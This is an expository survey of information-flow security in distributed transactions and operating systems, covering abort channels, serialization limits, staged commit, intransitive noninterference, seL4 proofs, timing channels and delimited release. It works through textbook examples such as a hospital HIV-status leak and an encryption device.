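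A participant often votes no because two transactions conflict, meaning that they use the same data and at least one of them writes to it. *Safe Serializable Secure Scheduling* (Sheff, Magrino and colleagues, 2018) calls the resulting leak an abort channel. In one of its examples, Gloria and Fred use the same online shop to buy the same computer chip from the same supplier. If Gloria's purchase aborts at the supplier, she can guess that somebody else is buying the chip. If it aborts at her bank because she is also paying for something else, the supplier can guess that she is making another payment. The bank could even abort purchases to control the order in which the supplier sells its chips.

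An abort carries at most one bit per attempted transaction, but this limit gives little protection because some systems can schedule over 100 million transactions per second.

The channel also exists inside a single computer. *Access Control and Information Flow in Transactional Memory* (Cohen, van der Meyden and Zuck, 2008) studies memory that lets several processors run transactions at once. One design resolves a conflict by aborting whichever transaction started later. Suppose High may read a memory block x but not write to it, while Low may do both. High starts a transaction, Low starts another, High reads x, and Low then tries to write to x. Low's transaction started later, so it aborts. If we delete High's actions, Low's write succeeds, so High has interfered with Low without writing anything.

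Cohen and van der Meyden's group also examined six combinations of rules for detecting conflicts and choosing which transaction to abort, and found that five leak information. In the sixth, a transaction aborts only when another commits a write to something it has read, so information flows from writer to reader, as the access rules already allow. To repair the other five, the group adds a list of which agents may abort which other agents' transactions. If High may not abort Low's transaction, High's aborts instead. However, Low can then keep High from ever finishing by repeatedly writing to x.

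*CoAgent* (2026), a system for teams of language-model agents, notifies an agent of a conflict and lets it repair its own work, whereas a classical database would block or abort the transaction. Repair wastes less work, but a notice of what has changed gives the agent more information than an abort alone.

### The hospital attack

Sheff and colleagues tested an abort channel using an example with two hospital employees, Patsy and Mallory. Only Patsy is allowed to see which patients have HIV, but Mallory can update patients' addresses. Patsy's program checks each patient's HIV status and reads the address only if the patient is HIV-positive. If Mallory updates an address while Patsy's transaction is reading it, Mallory's update may abort, and she learns from the abort that the patient has HIV.

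In a test, this attack ran for 90 minutes on Fabric, a system for programs that share data across several computers, with a simulated network delay of 100 milliseconds. Patsy's program checked one HIV-positive patient about once a second, and Mallory's updated that patient's address about as often. Mallory received roughly one abort for every 20 transactions Patsy attempted, so about every 20 seconds she learnt that the patient was HIV-positive.

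Because the test used a single patient, the aborts after the first revealed nothing new. Mallory would also need many attempts to be fairly sure that a patient is HIV-negative. If an HIV-positive patient causes an abort in one of every 20 attempts on average, the chance of seeing none is 36% in 20 attempts and about 5% in 60. However, she could run many such attacks in parallel.

Patsy's program can fix this by reading every patient's address, even when it doesn't need the address. Mallory's chance of an abort is then the same for all patients. In a repeat of the test with this change and a new commit protocol, a patient's HIV status did not affect Mallory's aborts.

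### A definition of security for transactions

Patsy's original program was at fault because it let a secret decide whether a less secret read took place. Sheff and colleagues asked whether leaks remain when every transaction is free of such faults. They model a run of the system as a set of events, and write e₁ → e₂ when e₁ happens before e₂ and may have influenced it. A transaction is secure on its own if, whenever e₁ → e₂ within it, the policy allows information to flow from e₁ to e₂. A set of transactions is serializable if the arrows between them never form a loop.

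The whole system also needs a security property. Noninterference for deterministic machines is too strict here, because transactions can start at any time and messages can take any amount of time to arrive. Sheff and colleagues therefore use relaxed observational determinism, which treats both as outside inputs:

if S ≈ S′ and N(E) ≈ N(E′), then E ≈ E′

Here S and S′ are starting states, E and E′ are runs that begin from them, and N(E) records when transactions started and messages arrived in E. The sign ≈ means "looks the same to the observer". If the starting states and outside inputs of two runs look the same to the observer, the runs must look the same too, even if their secrets differ.

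The property does not cover what agents signal by choosing when to start a transaction, or what a malicious network signals by delaying messages. It covers the order of events but not their timing.

### Four parties who cannot agree on an order

Sheff and colleagues used a single counterexample to prove that no secure protocol can serialize every set of transactions, even if each transaction is secure on its own.

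Alice and Bob run competing cloud services. Carol and Dave each want to end a job on Alice's cloud and start a new one on Bob's in a single transaction, so that each has exactly one job running at all times. Alice and Bob log the order in which jobs stop and start, and auditors may later check that the logs agree. The policy forbids interference between Alice and Bob, and between Carol and Dave.

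Carol's transaction consists of a message to Alice and a message to Bob, and so does Dave's. The policy allows both customers to send information to both clouds, so each transaction is secure on its own. The trouble comes when the messages cross:

1. Carol's message reaches Alice, and Dave's reaches Bob. The other two messages are still on their way.
2. Alice has heard only from Carol. For all she can tell, Dave isn't moving his job at all. The protocol must be able to finish Carol's transaction in that case, so Alice has to log it without waiting for Dave.
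3. Bob has heard only from Dave, and logs Dave's transaction for the same reason.
4. The remaining messages arrive. Alice's log now has Carol before Dave, and Bob's has Dave before Carol.

No single order fits both logs. To prevent this, at least one log would have to depend on what had reached the other cloud. For example, Alice could tell Bob that she had logged Carol's message first, and Bob could then hold Dave's job back until Carol's message arrived. But Bob would then learn the order in which messages reached Alice, which the policy forbids. Alice can't send this information through Carol either, because Carol would find out whether another customer was moving a job.

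The forbidden flow is small, since the order of two transactions is one bit and the order of ten is at most log₂ 10!, or about 22 bits. The counterexample also violates weaker definitions of security that only compare sets of possible runs, so relaxing noninterference to one of those definitions doesn't help.

A plan agreed in advance also fails. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that Carol always goes before Dave. If Dave's message reaches Bob first, Bob has to wait in case Carol's is coming, and if Carol isn't moving her job, he will wait forever. Sheff and colleagues remark that scheduling would be trivial if everyone knew beforehand exactly which transactions would start.

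### Which assumptions a designer can drop

The proof assumes an asynchronous network, which has no limit on how long a message may take. Many private networks do have a limit. Suppose every message arrives within one second and all the clocks agree. Carol writes the time of sending on both of her messages, and Dave does the same. Alice and Bob each wait until one second after the time on a message, when any message sent earlier must have arrived. They then log the jobs in order of the times on the messages, breaking ties by a rule fixed in advance. Their logs agree, although neither cloud has influenced the other.

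This scheme delays every job by a second. It can also fail if a message is late or if a customer writes different times on the two messages, and Alice and Bob can't compare what they received to detect either problem. Still, where the network is reliable and the customers have no reason to cheat, giving up this assumption looks least harmful.

The proof also assumes that the protocol uses no trusted third party. If all four parties trusted a scheduler, Carol and Dave could send it their requests, and it could pass them to both clouds in the same order. But the scheduler would then know about everyone's jobs, which competitors may be unwilling to allow.

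*Multi-Shard Private Transactions for Permissioned Blockchains* (Androulaki, De Caro and colleagues, 2020) reduces what such a scheduler needs to know. The parties privately send each database its own part of a transaction. They then post only hashes, short fingerprints that don't reveal the contents, to a shared ledger that puts all transactions in one order. Each database searches the ledger for hashes it recognises. Alice and Bob could agree on an order this way without hearing from each other.

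The ledger still shows everyone that a transaction took place, how many databases it involves, and the submitter's temporary key. The databases must all commit or all discard each transaction, so a database whose own checks succeeded can infer from a discard that another database's checks failed. Androulaki and colleagues thus avoid the theorem's restriction by adding a party that everyone can observe. They also assume a limit on message delays.

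A trusted party can hide aborts from outsiders too. In *Obladi*, Crooks, Burke and colleagues (2018) consider a medical practice that keeps encrypted records on a cloud server it doesn't trust. A trusted computer at the practice collects transactions and commits or aborts them only at the end of fixed periods, so the traffic to the server doesn't depend on which ones commit. In tests, the system handled between a twelfth and a fifth as many transactions as an ordinary one, and on one standard benchmark each transaction took about 70 times as long. The system doesn't hide staff members' activity from one another, because it was designed for staff who trust each other.

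Cryptography is a less promising solution. Sheff and colleagues allow that their argument might not cover a protocol whose messages differ only in ways that nobody has the computing power to detect, but they know of no protocol that would let Alice and Bob agree on an order without learning each other's secrets. Even a perfect protocol for joint computation must also reveal the order to them, and in the crossed-messages case at least one of them gets an order that depends on what reached the other. Cryptography could hide everything except that bit, which would satisfy a policy that allows the bit to be revealed, but not noninterference.

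The remaining option is to weaken the transactions' guarantees. *Correctness criteria for multilevel secure transactions* (Smith, Blaustein and colleagues, 1996) had already found a conflict between security and full transaction guarantees in databases with several levels of secrecy, and proposed weaker guarantees. *Multilevel secure transaction processing* (Atluri, Jajodia and colleagues, 1996) describes research that relaxes atomicity selectively. In the cloud example, Alice and Bob could keep inconsistent logs. Carol and Dave would each still have moved their jobs, and only the auditors would be worse off.

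### Transactions that form a chain

Many sets of transactions don't have this problem. Sheff and colleagues call a transaction monotonic if it is secure on its own and its events form a single chain (e₁ → e₂ → e₃ → …), so that each event may influence all the later ones.

They proved that a simple protocol can securely serialize any set of monotonic transactions. A transaction works along its chain of events and takes a lock before each one to keep conflicting transactions out. If another transaction already holds the lock, the new one waits. The wait can affect only later events, which the policy already allows earlier events to influence. All transactions take the locks they share in the same order, so two transactions can never wait for each other. When the chain is complete, confirmations travel back along it and release the locks. Everyone in the chain knew that a confirmation would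 come, so the only thing they learn from it is when it arrives.

Carol's transaction is not monotonic, because its events at Alice's cloud and Bob's cloud are not ordered relative to each other. If the policy allowed Alice to interfere with Bob, Carol and Dave could both send their requests to Alice, who would log them and pass them on to Bob in the same order. One-way flow from Alice's cloud to Bob's would therefore be enough.

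Sheff and colleagues also found that no secure, deadlock-free protocol can settle the order of two transactions before at least one has begun, or let the one that goes second influence the decision. This rules out negotiation between transactions over which goes first. The limit doesn't require every transaction to form a chain. For instance, if each transaction takes place entirely at one location, that location can finish one before starting the next.

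### Staged commit

A strict chain is slow because it does everything one step at a time, so Sheff and colleagues relaxed the condition. An event is visible to a location if it happens there or leads to a later event there in the same transaction. The relaxed condition requires that, for each location, every event visible to it happen before any event that is not.

Their protocol for such transactions, called staged commit, divides a transaction into stages according to who may learn of an abort. Each stage runs its own two-phase commit, and an abort goes only to the participants in that stage. Once a stage succeeds, the system marks it as precommitted, meaning it can't be undone but hasn't yet taken effect. If a later stage aborts, the system retries that stage and leaves the earlier ones alone. After all the stages have precommitted, commit messages travel through them in reverse order.

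The corrected hospital program handles the address in an early stage and the HIV status in a later one. The early stage determines whether Patsy or Mallory goes first, before the program reads the HIV status, so conflicts over the HIV status can no longer cause an abort at that stage.

A timing channel remains. The early stage stays precommitted until the later stages are ready, so if Patsy's program takes longer for HIV-positive patients, it also blocks Mallory's updates for longer. This isn't a leak under relaxed observational determinism, which defines the arrival of a commit message as an outside input. But a secret participant who can choose the delay can use it to send a message, as with the acknowledgements to Low. Sheff and colleagues leave such channels to separate defences. They also acknowledge that a less trustworthy participant in a late stage could in theory hold up the earlier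 stages indefinitely.

They added staged commit to Fabric and changed its compiler to reject programs that break the relaxed condition. The compiler protects secrecy but not integrity, which would need further checks while the program runs. They had to change 113 of 350 lines in the hospital programs, and 50 of 352 in a small blog application. These are the average times per transaction:

| Transaction | Stages | Two-phase commit | Staged commit | Increase |
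|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patsy's check | 3 | 6.38 ms | 9.17 ms | 44% |
| Editing a blog post | 2 | 1.01 ms | 1.03 ms | 2% |
| Commenting on a post | 3 | 1.01 ms | 1.30 ms | 29% |

All the programs ran on one machine, so messages took almost no time. Over a real network, each stage needs its own round trip, so two additional stages would add about 200 milliseconds if each round trip took 100 milliseconds.

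The compiler could not handle the online shop. To prevent deadlock between programs that strangers might add later, Fabric requires each stage to involve a strict subset of the people in the stage before it. A purchase has to update the supplier's stock, where only the supplier can see a conflict, and Gloria's account, where only Gloria and the bank can. Neither group contains the other, so the two updates can't share a transaction. A closed system could fix an order for this application, such as updating the supplier's stock first, but adding new applications might then be difficult.

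### Shared objects that reveal only their results

Like transactions, shared data structures such as counters and stacks can reveal more than the results they return. *Non-Leaking Concurrent Objects* (Attiya, Oshman and colleagues, 2026) studies these structures, including the max register, which returns the highest number that anyone has written. An auction could use a max register to find the winning bid, but a careless implementation would also reveal losing bids to the programs that use the register.

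Their standard allows a program to learn only what its own results and the structure's specification imply. If a program adds one to a counter and gets 5, then later adds one again and gets 8, it is allowed to learn that others added to the counter twice in between, because no other history is possible. If it reads 5 and then 8 from a max register, it must not be able to learn whether anyone wrote 6 or 7. This standard is weaker than noninterference because the results can carry information from one program to another.

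Attiya and colleagues built several structures that meet versions of this standard, including a max register with a fixed upper limit. Their stack splits each item into two random parts that are meaningless on their own. If two programs race to remove the same item, the loser sees at most one part.

They also proved that no max register without an upper limit can fully meet the standard if each memory cell has finitely many states and every operation must finish regardless of what other programs do. A writer can keep writing larger numbers, spread over more and more cells, so that a reader never finishes searching for the highest. The reader could finish if it alerted the writer, which would then leave it a number to return. But the writer would then learn that another program is reading, which the specification doesn't reveal.

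## An encryption device between two networks: flow only through a trusted intermediary

Rushby's main example of a system in which information may leave only by certain routes is an encryption device that connects a private network to a public one. The device has four parts, which count as agents here. Red receives plain-text messages from the private network. It passes the body of each message to Crypto, which encrypts it, and the header to Bypass, which leaves it readable because switches on the public network need it to route the message. Black recombines the header and the encrypted body and sends them out. Red must have no route to Black except through Crypto and Bypass.

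The flow policy therefore lists Red ⇝ Crypto, Red ⇝ Bypass, Crypto ⇝ Black and Bypass ⇝ Black, but not Red ⇝ Black. Under the 1982 definition, deleting everything Red did must then make no difference to Black. But all of Black's messages come from Red, so a device that met the definition couldn't deliver any. Adding Red ⇝ Black to the policy would permit delivery, but would also let Red send Black the unencrypted text.

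Many organisations need policies that let information flow only through a trusted intermediary. In multilevel military systems, information may come back down to lower clearances only through a downgrader, a trusted component that decides what to release. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues, 2018) includes the examples of handing out battle plans and answering freedom of information requests.

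Defining security for such policies took several attempts. Goguen and Meseguer proposed a method in 1982 and recognised two years later that it was wrong. Rushby had earlier tried removing the intended channels from a design and proving that the remaining parts were isolated from each other, but this method had a subtle flaw. He credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory definition, which they published in polished form in 1987.

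### A purge that depends on what happens next

Haigh and Young used the same equation with a different purge. The original purge for Black deletes all of Red's actions, while theirs deletes a Red action only if neither Crypto nor Bypass acts after it. The resulting property is called intransitive noninterference.

The exact definition works backwards through a history to collect the agents who may have influenced u by a permitted chain. The notation aα means a history that begins with action a and continues with α.

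- sources(empty history, u) = {u}.
- sources(aα, u) is sources(α, u) with dom(a) added, if dom(a) ⇝ v for some v in sources(α, u).
- Otherwise, sources(aα, u) = sources(α, u).

The revised purge, ipurge(α, u), keeps an action if the agent who performs it is among the sources of the history from that action onwards, and deletes it if not. A system is secure when, for every history α and action a,

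output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, ipurge(α, dom(a))), a)

Suppose Red's action *load* puts a message in the device, Crypto's action *encrypt* places an encrypted copy of any loaded message in a tray, and Black's action *read* returns whatever is in the tray. For the history *load*, *encrypt*, the purge works backwards from the last action, starting with {Black} as the set of sources. Crypto may interfere with Black, so Crypto joins the set and *encrypt* stays. Red may interfere with Crypto, so Red joins too and *load* stays. The purge deletes nothing, so the policy allows Black to read the encrypted message.

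In the reverse order, *encrypt* then *load*, the last action is Red's, and the set still contains only Black. Red may not interfere with Black, so the purge deletes *load* but keeps *encrypt*. Black's *read* must therefore return what it would have returned if Red had never loaded a message. It does, because the tray is empty either way. A device that showed Black a light whenever Red loaded a message would fail this requirement.

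The 1982 purge reduces both histories to *encrypt* alone, so it rejects the working device. If the policy is transitive, the two purges always agree, because whenever a permitted chain leads from one agent to another, the policy also lists the direct pair.

This matters when one agent passes on another's results in joint work. For the three agents who divided up tasks in a line, ordinary noninterference required the policy to list A ⇝ C, which would also have permitted a direct link from A to C. The revised definition allows the same work without A ⇝ C in the policy, and still forbids the direct link.

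### Checking single steps

Rushby's unwinding theorem for intransitive policies changes only one of the three conditions on single steps. Step consistency required that an action never turn two states that look alike to u into states u can tell apart. The weaker condition applies only if the states also look alike to the agent who acts:

if s ~ᵤ t and s ~ t for dom(a), then step(s, a) ~ᵤ step(t, a)

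What u sees after an action may depend on what u and the acting agent could see before it. Output consistency and local respect for the policy do not change.

The proof again runs two copies of the machine, one on the full history and one on the purged history. This time the copies must look alike to every source of the remaining actions, not only to u. Suppose the next action is a, and v is any source of the actions after it.

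If the purge keeps a, both copies perform it. The agent who performs a is then also a source, so the copies look alike to that agent as well as to v, and by weak step consistency they still look alike to v afterwards. If the purge deletes a, only one copy performs it. The agent who performs a may not interfere with any source of what follows, so by local respect that copy looks unchanged to all of them. When the history ends, the only source left is u, so u gets the same output from both copies. Rushby also had a computer check the proof.

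His example has four agents, U, V, W and X, and three registers, u, v and x, which all start at 0. U and V may each interfere with W, and W may interfere with X, but U and V may not interfere with X directly. U's action sets u to 1, and V's sets v to 2. W's action sets x to u + v, and X's action outputs x. In an insecure variant, X's action outputs u + v directly.

| History | History after the revised purge for X | Secure machine: X's output after each | Variant: X's output after each |
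|---|---|---|---|
| U, W | U, W | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| W, U | W | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| U, W, V | U, W | 1 and 1 | 3 and 1 |

The variant gives itself away whenever U or V acts without W acting afterwards.

To apply the theorem, let U see register u, V see v, X see x, and W see both u and v. The secure machine fails the original step consistency condition because two states that differ only in u look alike to X, but W's action gives them different values of x. The weaker condition does not apply to this pair because W can tell the states apart. In the variant, output consistency requires X's view to include the sum u + v. U's action changes that sum although U is not allowed to interfere with X, so local respect fails.

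Haigh and Young had published their own unwinding theorem, which kept the original step consistency condition. Rushby argued that the secure machine could satisfy that condition only if X's view included u and v, and that it was then hard to see how to use the theorem to distinguish the machine from its insecure variant.

Rushby's theorem gives a simple rule for systems that control who can read and write each storage location. If one agent can write to a location that another can read, the policy must list that pair. If the policy lists only A to B and B to C, then A can write where B reads and B can write where C reads, but A can't write where C reads. Rushby's corresponding rule for ordinary noninterference also requires B to be able to read everything A can, and C everything B can, so C could read everything A can.

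### Learning more than the intermediaries could know

Van der Meyden (2007), in *What, Indeed, Is Intransitive Noninterference?*, argued that Haigh and Young's definition still permits flows it should forbid. His counterexample has two secret agents, H1 and H2, each with its own downgrader, D1 and D2. Both downgraders report to a public agent, L. The policy is H1 ⇝ D1 ⇝ L and H2 ⇝ D2 ⇝ L, with no other links. Lowercase h1, h2, d1 and d2 denote the corresponding agents' actions.

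Suppose that L sees 0 until both secret agents have acted and each downgrader has acted after its own secret agent. L then sees 1 if H1 acted first and 2 if H2 did. In the histories h1, h2, d1, d2 and h2, h1, d1, d2, a downgrader acts after each secret action, so the revised purge for L deletes nothing and keeps the actions in their original order. The two purged histories are different, so the definition allows L to see different things, and the system passes.

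But neither downgrader is allowed to know the order. D1 may learn only about H1, and D2 only about H2. Even if they pooled everything they are allowed to know, they couldn't work out the order, because they have no common clock. L therefore learns a bit that the downgraders could not have given it. In *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (2008), van der Meyden states the relevant principle, that whatever an agent knows about others should follow from the combined knowledge of the agents who can affect that agent.

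His repair, TA-security, defines for each agent u a record, ta(α, u), of the most that u may know about past actions after history α. The record grows as follows.

- Before anything happens, every agent's record is empty, written ε.
- If agent w performs action a after history α, and w may not interfere with u, then u's record stays the same.
- If w may interfere with u, then u's new record is the triple (ta(α, u), ta(α, w), a). It consists of u's old record, w's record at that moment, and the action.

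A system is TA-secure if, whenever two histories give u the same record, u observes the same thing after both.

Take h1, h2, d1, d2. When H1 acts, D1's record becomes (ε, ε, h1). H2's action doesn't change it, but gives D2 the record (ε, ε, h2). When D1 acts, L's record becomes (ε, (ε, ε, h1), d1). When D2 acts, it becomes

((ε, (ε, ε, h1), d1), (ε, ε, h2), d2)

If H2 acts before H1 instead, D1, D2 and L each end up with the same record as before. A TA-secure system must therefore show L the same thing in both cases. This system is not TA-secure because it shows 1 in one case and 2 in the other.

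If H1 and H2 shared one downgrader, D, its record would be ((ε, ε, h1), ε, h2) after h1 then h2, and ((ε, ε, h2), ε, h1) after h2 then h1. Because these records differ, D would be allowed to know which action came first and to tell L.

Eggert and colleagues describe TA-security as Haigh and Young's property plus a rule about swaps. Under this rule, two neighbouring actions can swap places without u noticing, unless u or an agent who acts from that point on may observe both of the agents involved. With separate downgraders, no agent may observe both H1 and H2, so h1 and h2 can always swap.

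Rushby's unwinding conditions are sound and complete for TA-security. They were therefore stricter than the definition he was trying to establish, and a system that satisfies them can't leak the order of the two senders' actions. This result applies only to deterministic systems. In *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems*, Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang propose several ways of extending TA-security to systems that make choices at random or leave them open.

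### Which definitions an algorithm can check

TA-security still lets an intermediary pass on information it has never observed. Suppose a downgrader D always observes 0, whatever a secret agent H does, but D's action makes L's display show whether H has acted. The system is TA-secure because D is allowed to know about H, even though D has not observed the information it releases. Van der Meyden therefore also defined TO-security, under which D can transmit only what it has observed. A variant, ITO-security, also lets D's action transmit what D observes as an immediate result of that action.

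Eggert and colleagues determined which of these properties an algorithm can check for any finite-state machine. Each definition in the table implies all those below it, and *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* (2007), by van der Meyden, gives these implications for two kinds of state machine. None of the reverse implications holds in general, but all five definitions agree for transitive policies.

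| Definition | What u's observations may depend on | Can an algorithm always decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original noninterference | Actions by agents who may interfere with u directly | Yes, in polynomial time |
| TO-security | Those actions, plus what their agents had observed beforehand | No |
| ITO-security | The same, plus what each action immediately showed its agent | No |
| TA-security | Those actions, plus the most their agents could have known | Yes, in polynomial time |
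| Haigh and Young's definition | All actions linked to u by a permitted chain, in order | Yes, in polynomial time |

Whether a downgrader releases only what it has seen is undecidable, so no program can give the right answer for every machine. A designer who wants this property therefore can't rely on an automatic check, though the property can still hold for a particular machine, and somebody may be able to prove that it does.

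Haigh and Young's definition is easy to check because every insecure system has a simple counterexample. It consists of a reachable state, one action by an agent A, and a later sequence of actions by agents whom A may not influence, after which some agent u whom A may not influence can tell whether A's action took place. A program can therefore run two copies of the machine from each state, one with A's action and one without, let only those other agents act, and look for a difference. A machine with 1,000 states has at most a million pairs of states to examine for each choice of A's action and u. Earlier researchers had only a doubly exponential bound.

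### The seL4 proof

An operating system has far too many states to search exhaustively, so verifying one requires a proof. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of intransitive noninterference for the 8,830 lines of C code in the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory, the processor and messages. Here the microkernel divides programs into partitions and enforces a policy about which partitions may send information to which others. The proof assumes that all the programs are malicious and working together to break the policy.

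The property, nonleakage, protects what a partition contains but not the fact that it has run, because the partitions take turns on a fixed timetable that they may all know. If two starting states look the same to the scheduler and to every partition that may influence partition p over the next n steps, then the states reached after n steps must look the same to p.

Murray and colleagues proved this for an abstract specification of the kernel and then transferred it to the C code, using an earlier proof that the code behaves as the specification requires. The earlier proof took about 25 person-years. The new work took 51 person-months, about 23 of them spent making the specification more definite. When a specification leaves a choice open, the code can resolve it in a way that leaks a secret, so the group had to remove every such choice that a user could see.

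The proof exposed channels that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. A program accesses an object through an unforgeable token, and the kernel deletes the object when its last token disappears. A partition that deleted its own token could therefore find out whether another partition still had one. To prevent this, the group required a spare copy of every token that crosses a partition boundary, stored where no partition can reach it. The last token then never disappears, but this also means that nobody can remove a communication channel once the system is running.

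The result also depends on the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code being correct, and on someone setting up the partitions correctly. It further assumes that devices can't write directly to memory and that all interrupts except the timer's are off, so programs have to keep checking whether a device needs attention. These restrictions are common in systems built to keep partitions apart.

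Later proofs extended the result to other processors. In 2026, the seL4 Foundation announced in *seL4 News* that the company Proofcraft had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. The Foundation also released a version of seL4 that fixed security problems in code that the proofs do not cover. Anthropic had reported several of these problems.

### Timing on seL4

The 2013 proof leaves out timing channels. A partition could overrun its turn by making a system call just before the end. Caches, which hold recently used data for faster access, create another timing channel. One program can fill a cache with its own data, wait for another program to run, and then time how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the other program used. As *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) notes, the seL4 verification does not model time, so it can't support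 any claim about such channels.

Time protection is a set of measures against timing channels. The kernel gives each partition its own share of the larger caches. At every switch between partitions, it resets the smaller caches, which it can't divide, then waits until a fixed time to start the next partition. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, tested one part of time protection by having one partition send bits through its use of a system call while another timed the same call. The channel's capacity was 0.0096 bits when the partitions shared a copy of the kernel. With separate copies, it was 0.0001 bits, no more than sampling error would produce.

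Buckley and colleagues also proved that time protection works if the hardware meets certain requirements and the kernel accesses only memory addresses that belong to the right partition. Showing that seL4 meets the second condition has been harder. According to *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026), the first approach would have required repairing hundreds of existing proofs, so the group switched to another. In September 2026 this work was still in progress, and it covered only partitions that are not allowed to communicate at all.

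One-way communication is harder still, because the receiver can affect the sender's timing just by reading. If both use the same memory, the receiver's reads can push the sender's data out of the cache, causing a delay that the sender can detect. Notifications cause a similar problem, because the kernel has to write to the receiver's memory, and how long this takes depends on the state of the receiver's cache. As with acknowledgements from the secret network, the delivery mechanism itself creates the forbidden flow.

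Sison reports that copying data between separate buffers during the switch closes the channel and adds about 19% to 34% overhead per page of memory. His group is building a version for hardware that can reset a chosen part of the cache, but has not yet verified it.

### How much the intermediary passes on

A proof that information flows from Red to Black only through Crypto and Bypass doesn't show that Crypto encrypts anything. If Crypto copied the text unchanged, the revised purge would keep the same actions and the device would still meet the definition of security. Rushby says in a footnote that specifying what Crypto and Bypass must do is a separate problem.

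The definition doesn't limit how much information can flow either. If each header has 64 bits that Red can fill in freely and Bypass forwards them all, Red can send a long message unencrypted, 64 bits at a time. If Bypass instead accepts only 256 approved headers, Red can still send 8 bits per message by choosing among them. To reduce this to zero, Bypass would have to send the same header every time, and the network could then deliver messages to only one place. Red could also signal by varying the number of messages it sends, unless Crypto and Bypass produce the same traffic whatever Red does.

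As Eggert and colleagues explain, the security argument for the device has two parts. The architecture ensures that nothing gets around Crypto and Bypass, and a separate check ensures that these two follow their own rules, such as encrypting all output or accepting only certain headers. Red can then be full of malicious code, because only the two intermediaries need to be trustworthy. This works well if the intermediaries are small enough to verify, as a cipher or a header check may be. A downgrader that has to judge whether a battle plan is safe to release is much harder to verify, because somebody must first define "safe to release" precisely.

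## Two agents looking for a meeting time: releasing the answer and nothing else

Deciding what calendar information two people may share to arrange a meeting is much easier than deciding what can safely be released from a battle plan. Suppose agents A and B hold private calendars covering the same 16 slots and need one slot when both are free. They should learn that slot and nothing else about each other's calendars.

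Noninterference rules out this exchange between agents A and B in both directions, because each agent's bookings can change the answer the other gets. Intransitive noninterference could force every answer through a trusted scheduler, but it wouldn't limit what the scheduler sends to B.

### How much the answer reveals

Take a single slot first. Each agent is free with probability one half, independently of the other, and both learn only whether they are both free. If A is free, the answer tells A exactly whether B is, which is one bit. If A is busy, the answer is always no, and A learns nothing. Let X be 1 if A is free and 0 if not, let Y be the same for B, and let Z be the answer. Then

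I(Y;Z|X) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

where the left side is how much Z reveals about Y to someone who already knows X. A learns half a bit on average, and so does B.

With 16 slots, the amount of information released depends on which question the agents ask. Suppose B is free in eight of the slots and A is free in each slot with probability one half.

| What the agents learn | Answers B could get | What B learns about A's calendar, on average |
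|---|---|---|
| All common free slots | 256 | 8 bits |
| The earliest common free slot | 9 | 1.99 bits |
| Whether there is a common free slot | 2 | 0.04 bits |

If the scheduler returns the earliest common slot, B can infer that A is busy at every earlier time when B is free. For example, if B is free at 9, 11 and 2 o'clock and the answer is 2 o'clock, A must be busy at 9 and 11. A scheduler that picked a common slot at random would not reveal this.

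### Delimited release

Declassification is the deliberate release of information that a policy would otherwise protect. Once a program may declassify information, noninterference no longer holds, and the program needs another guarantee that it releases only what its designer intended. In *A Model for Delimited Information Release* (2004), Sabelfeld and Myers proposed one that treats the released expression as part of the policy.

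Let e be the released expression, here the earliest common free slot, and let M and M′ be any two starting states. A program satisfies delimited release towards B if

whenever M and M′ look the same to B, and e(M) = e(M′), the program's results from M and M′ also look the same to B

If there are several released expressions, the condition applies only when all of them agree. If there are none, it reduces to noninterference.

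Suppose B's calendar is the same in both states. In M, A is free at 2 and 3 o'clock, and in M′ only at 2 o'clock. The earliest common slot is 2 o'clock either way, so B must not see any difference. A program that also showed B how many free slots A has would fail, because B would see a count of 2 in one run and 1 in the other.

The condition also rules out programs that misuse a permitted release. In one of Sabelfeld and Myers's examples, a program may publish the average salary of a group of employees. A malicious version first overwrites everyone's salary with the first employee's and then publishes the "average". If two employees earn 2 and 3 in one run, and 3 and 2 in another, the true average is the same in both, but the malicious program publishes 2 in the first run and 3 in the second. A scheduler could do the same by overwriting A's calendar with an encoding of A's medical notes before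 it looks for a common slot.

To prevent this automatically, Sabelfeld and Myers give typing rules that forbid a program from changing a variable before using it in a release. They prove that every program that follows the rules satisfies delimited release. The rules also reject some harmless programs, such as one that replaces a secret number with 0 if it is even or 1 if it is odd, and then releases the result.

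Delimited release compares final results only when both runs finish, so it does not cover how long a program takes. It also ignores how hard a released value is to decode. Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification* that if a policy permits releasing f(h), and f gives a different result for every secret h, then a program that publishes h itself satisfies the condition. A policy that lets A publish an encrypted calendar would therefore also let A publish the calendar unencrypted, if each calendar has a different ciphertext.

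### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sort release policies by four questions:

- What may the program release? B may learn a common free slot but not the titles of A's appointments.
- Who controls the release? A's owner decides which slots B can ask about, and B can't change them.
- Where may the release happen? Only the scheduler's final answer may depend on both calendars, and error messages may not. This question also covers policies that name an intermediary, as for the encryption device.
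- When may it happen? B learns the slot only after A's owner has accepted the invitation.

A policy that controls only one aspect of a release, such as how much is revealed at a time, can leave a serious vulnerability. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may see at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. If the shop can choose which four, it can collect all 16 digits in four purchases.

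Goguen and Meseguer (1982) could already express some policies about timing. *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference* (Zhang, 2010) describes their method as attaching a condition to each ban on interference, so that the purge deletes an action only if the condition holds. In the 1982 paper, the conditions depended on what had happened before the action. For the calendars, A could be banned from interfering with B until A accepts an invitation from B. Zhang also allows conditions on later actions, which extends the approach to intransitive noninterference.

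CoCon is a web system that handles papers and reviews for academic conferences, and its developers proved that it releases information only under specified conditions. Sudeep Kanav, Peter Lammich and Andrei Popescu presented it in 2014, and two conferences later used it. One guarantee is that a group of users can learn nothing about a review unless at least one of them has a recognised reason to see it. The reviewer may see it at any time, committee members without a conflict of interest once discussion opens, and the paper's authors once the committee announces its decisions. The guarantee covers groups because users can pool what they know.

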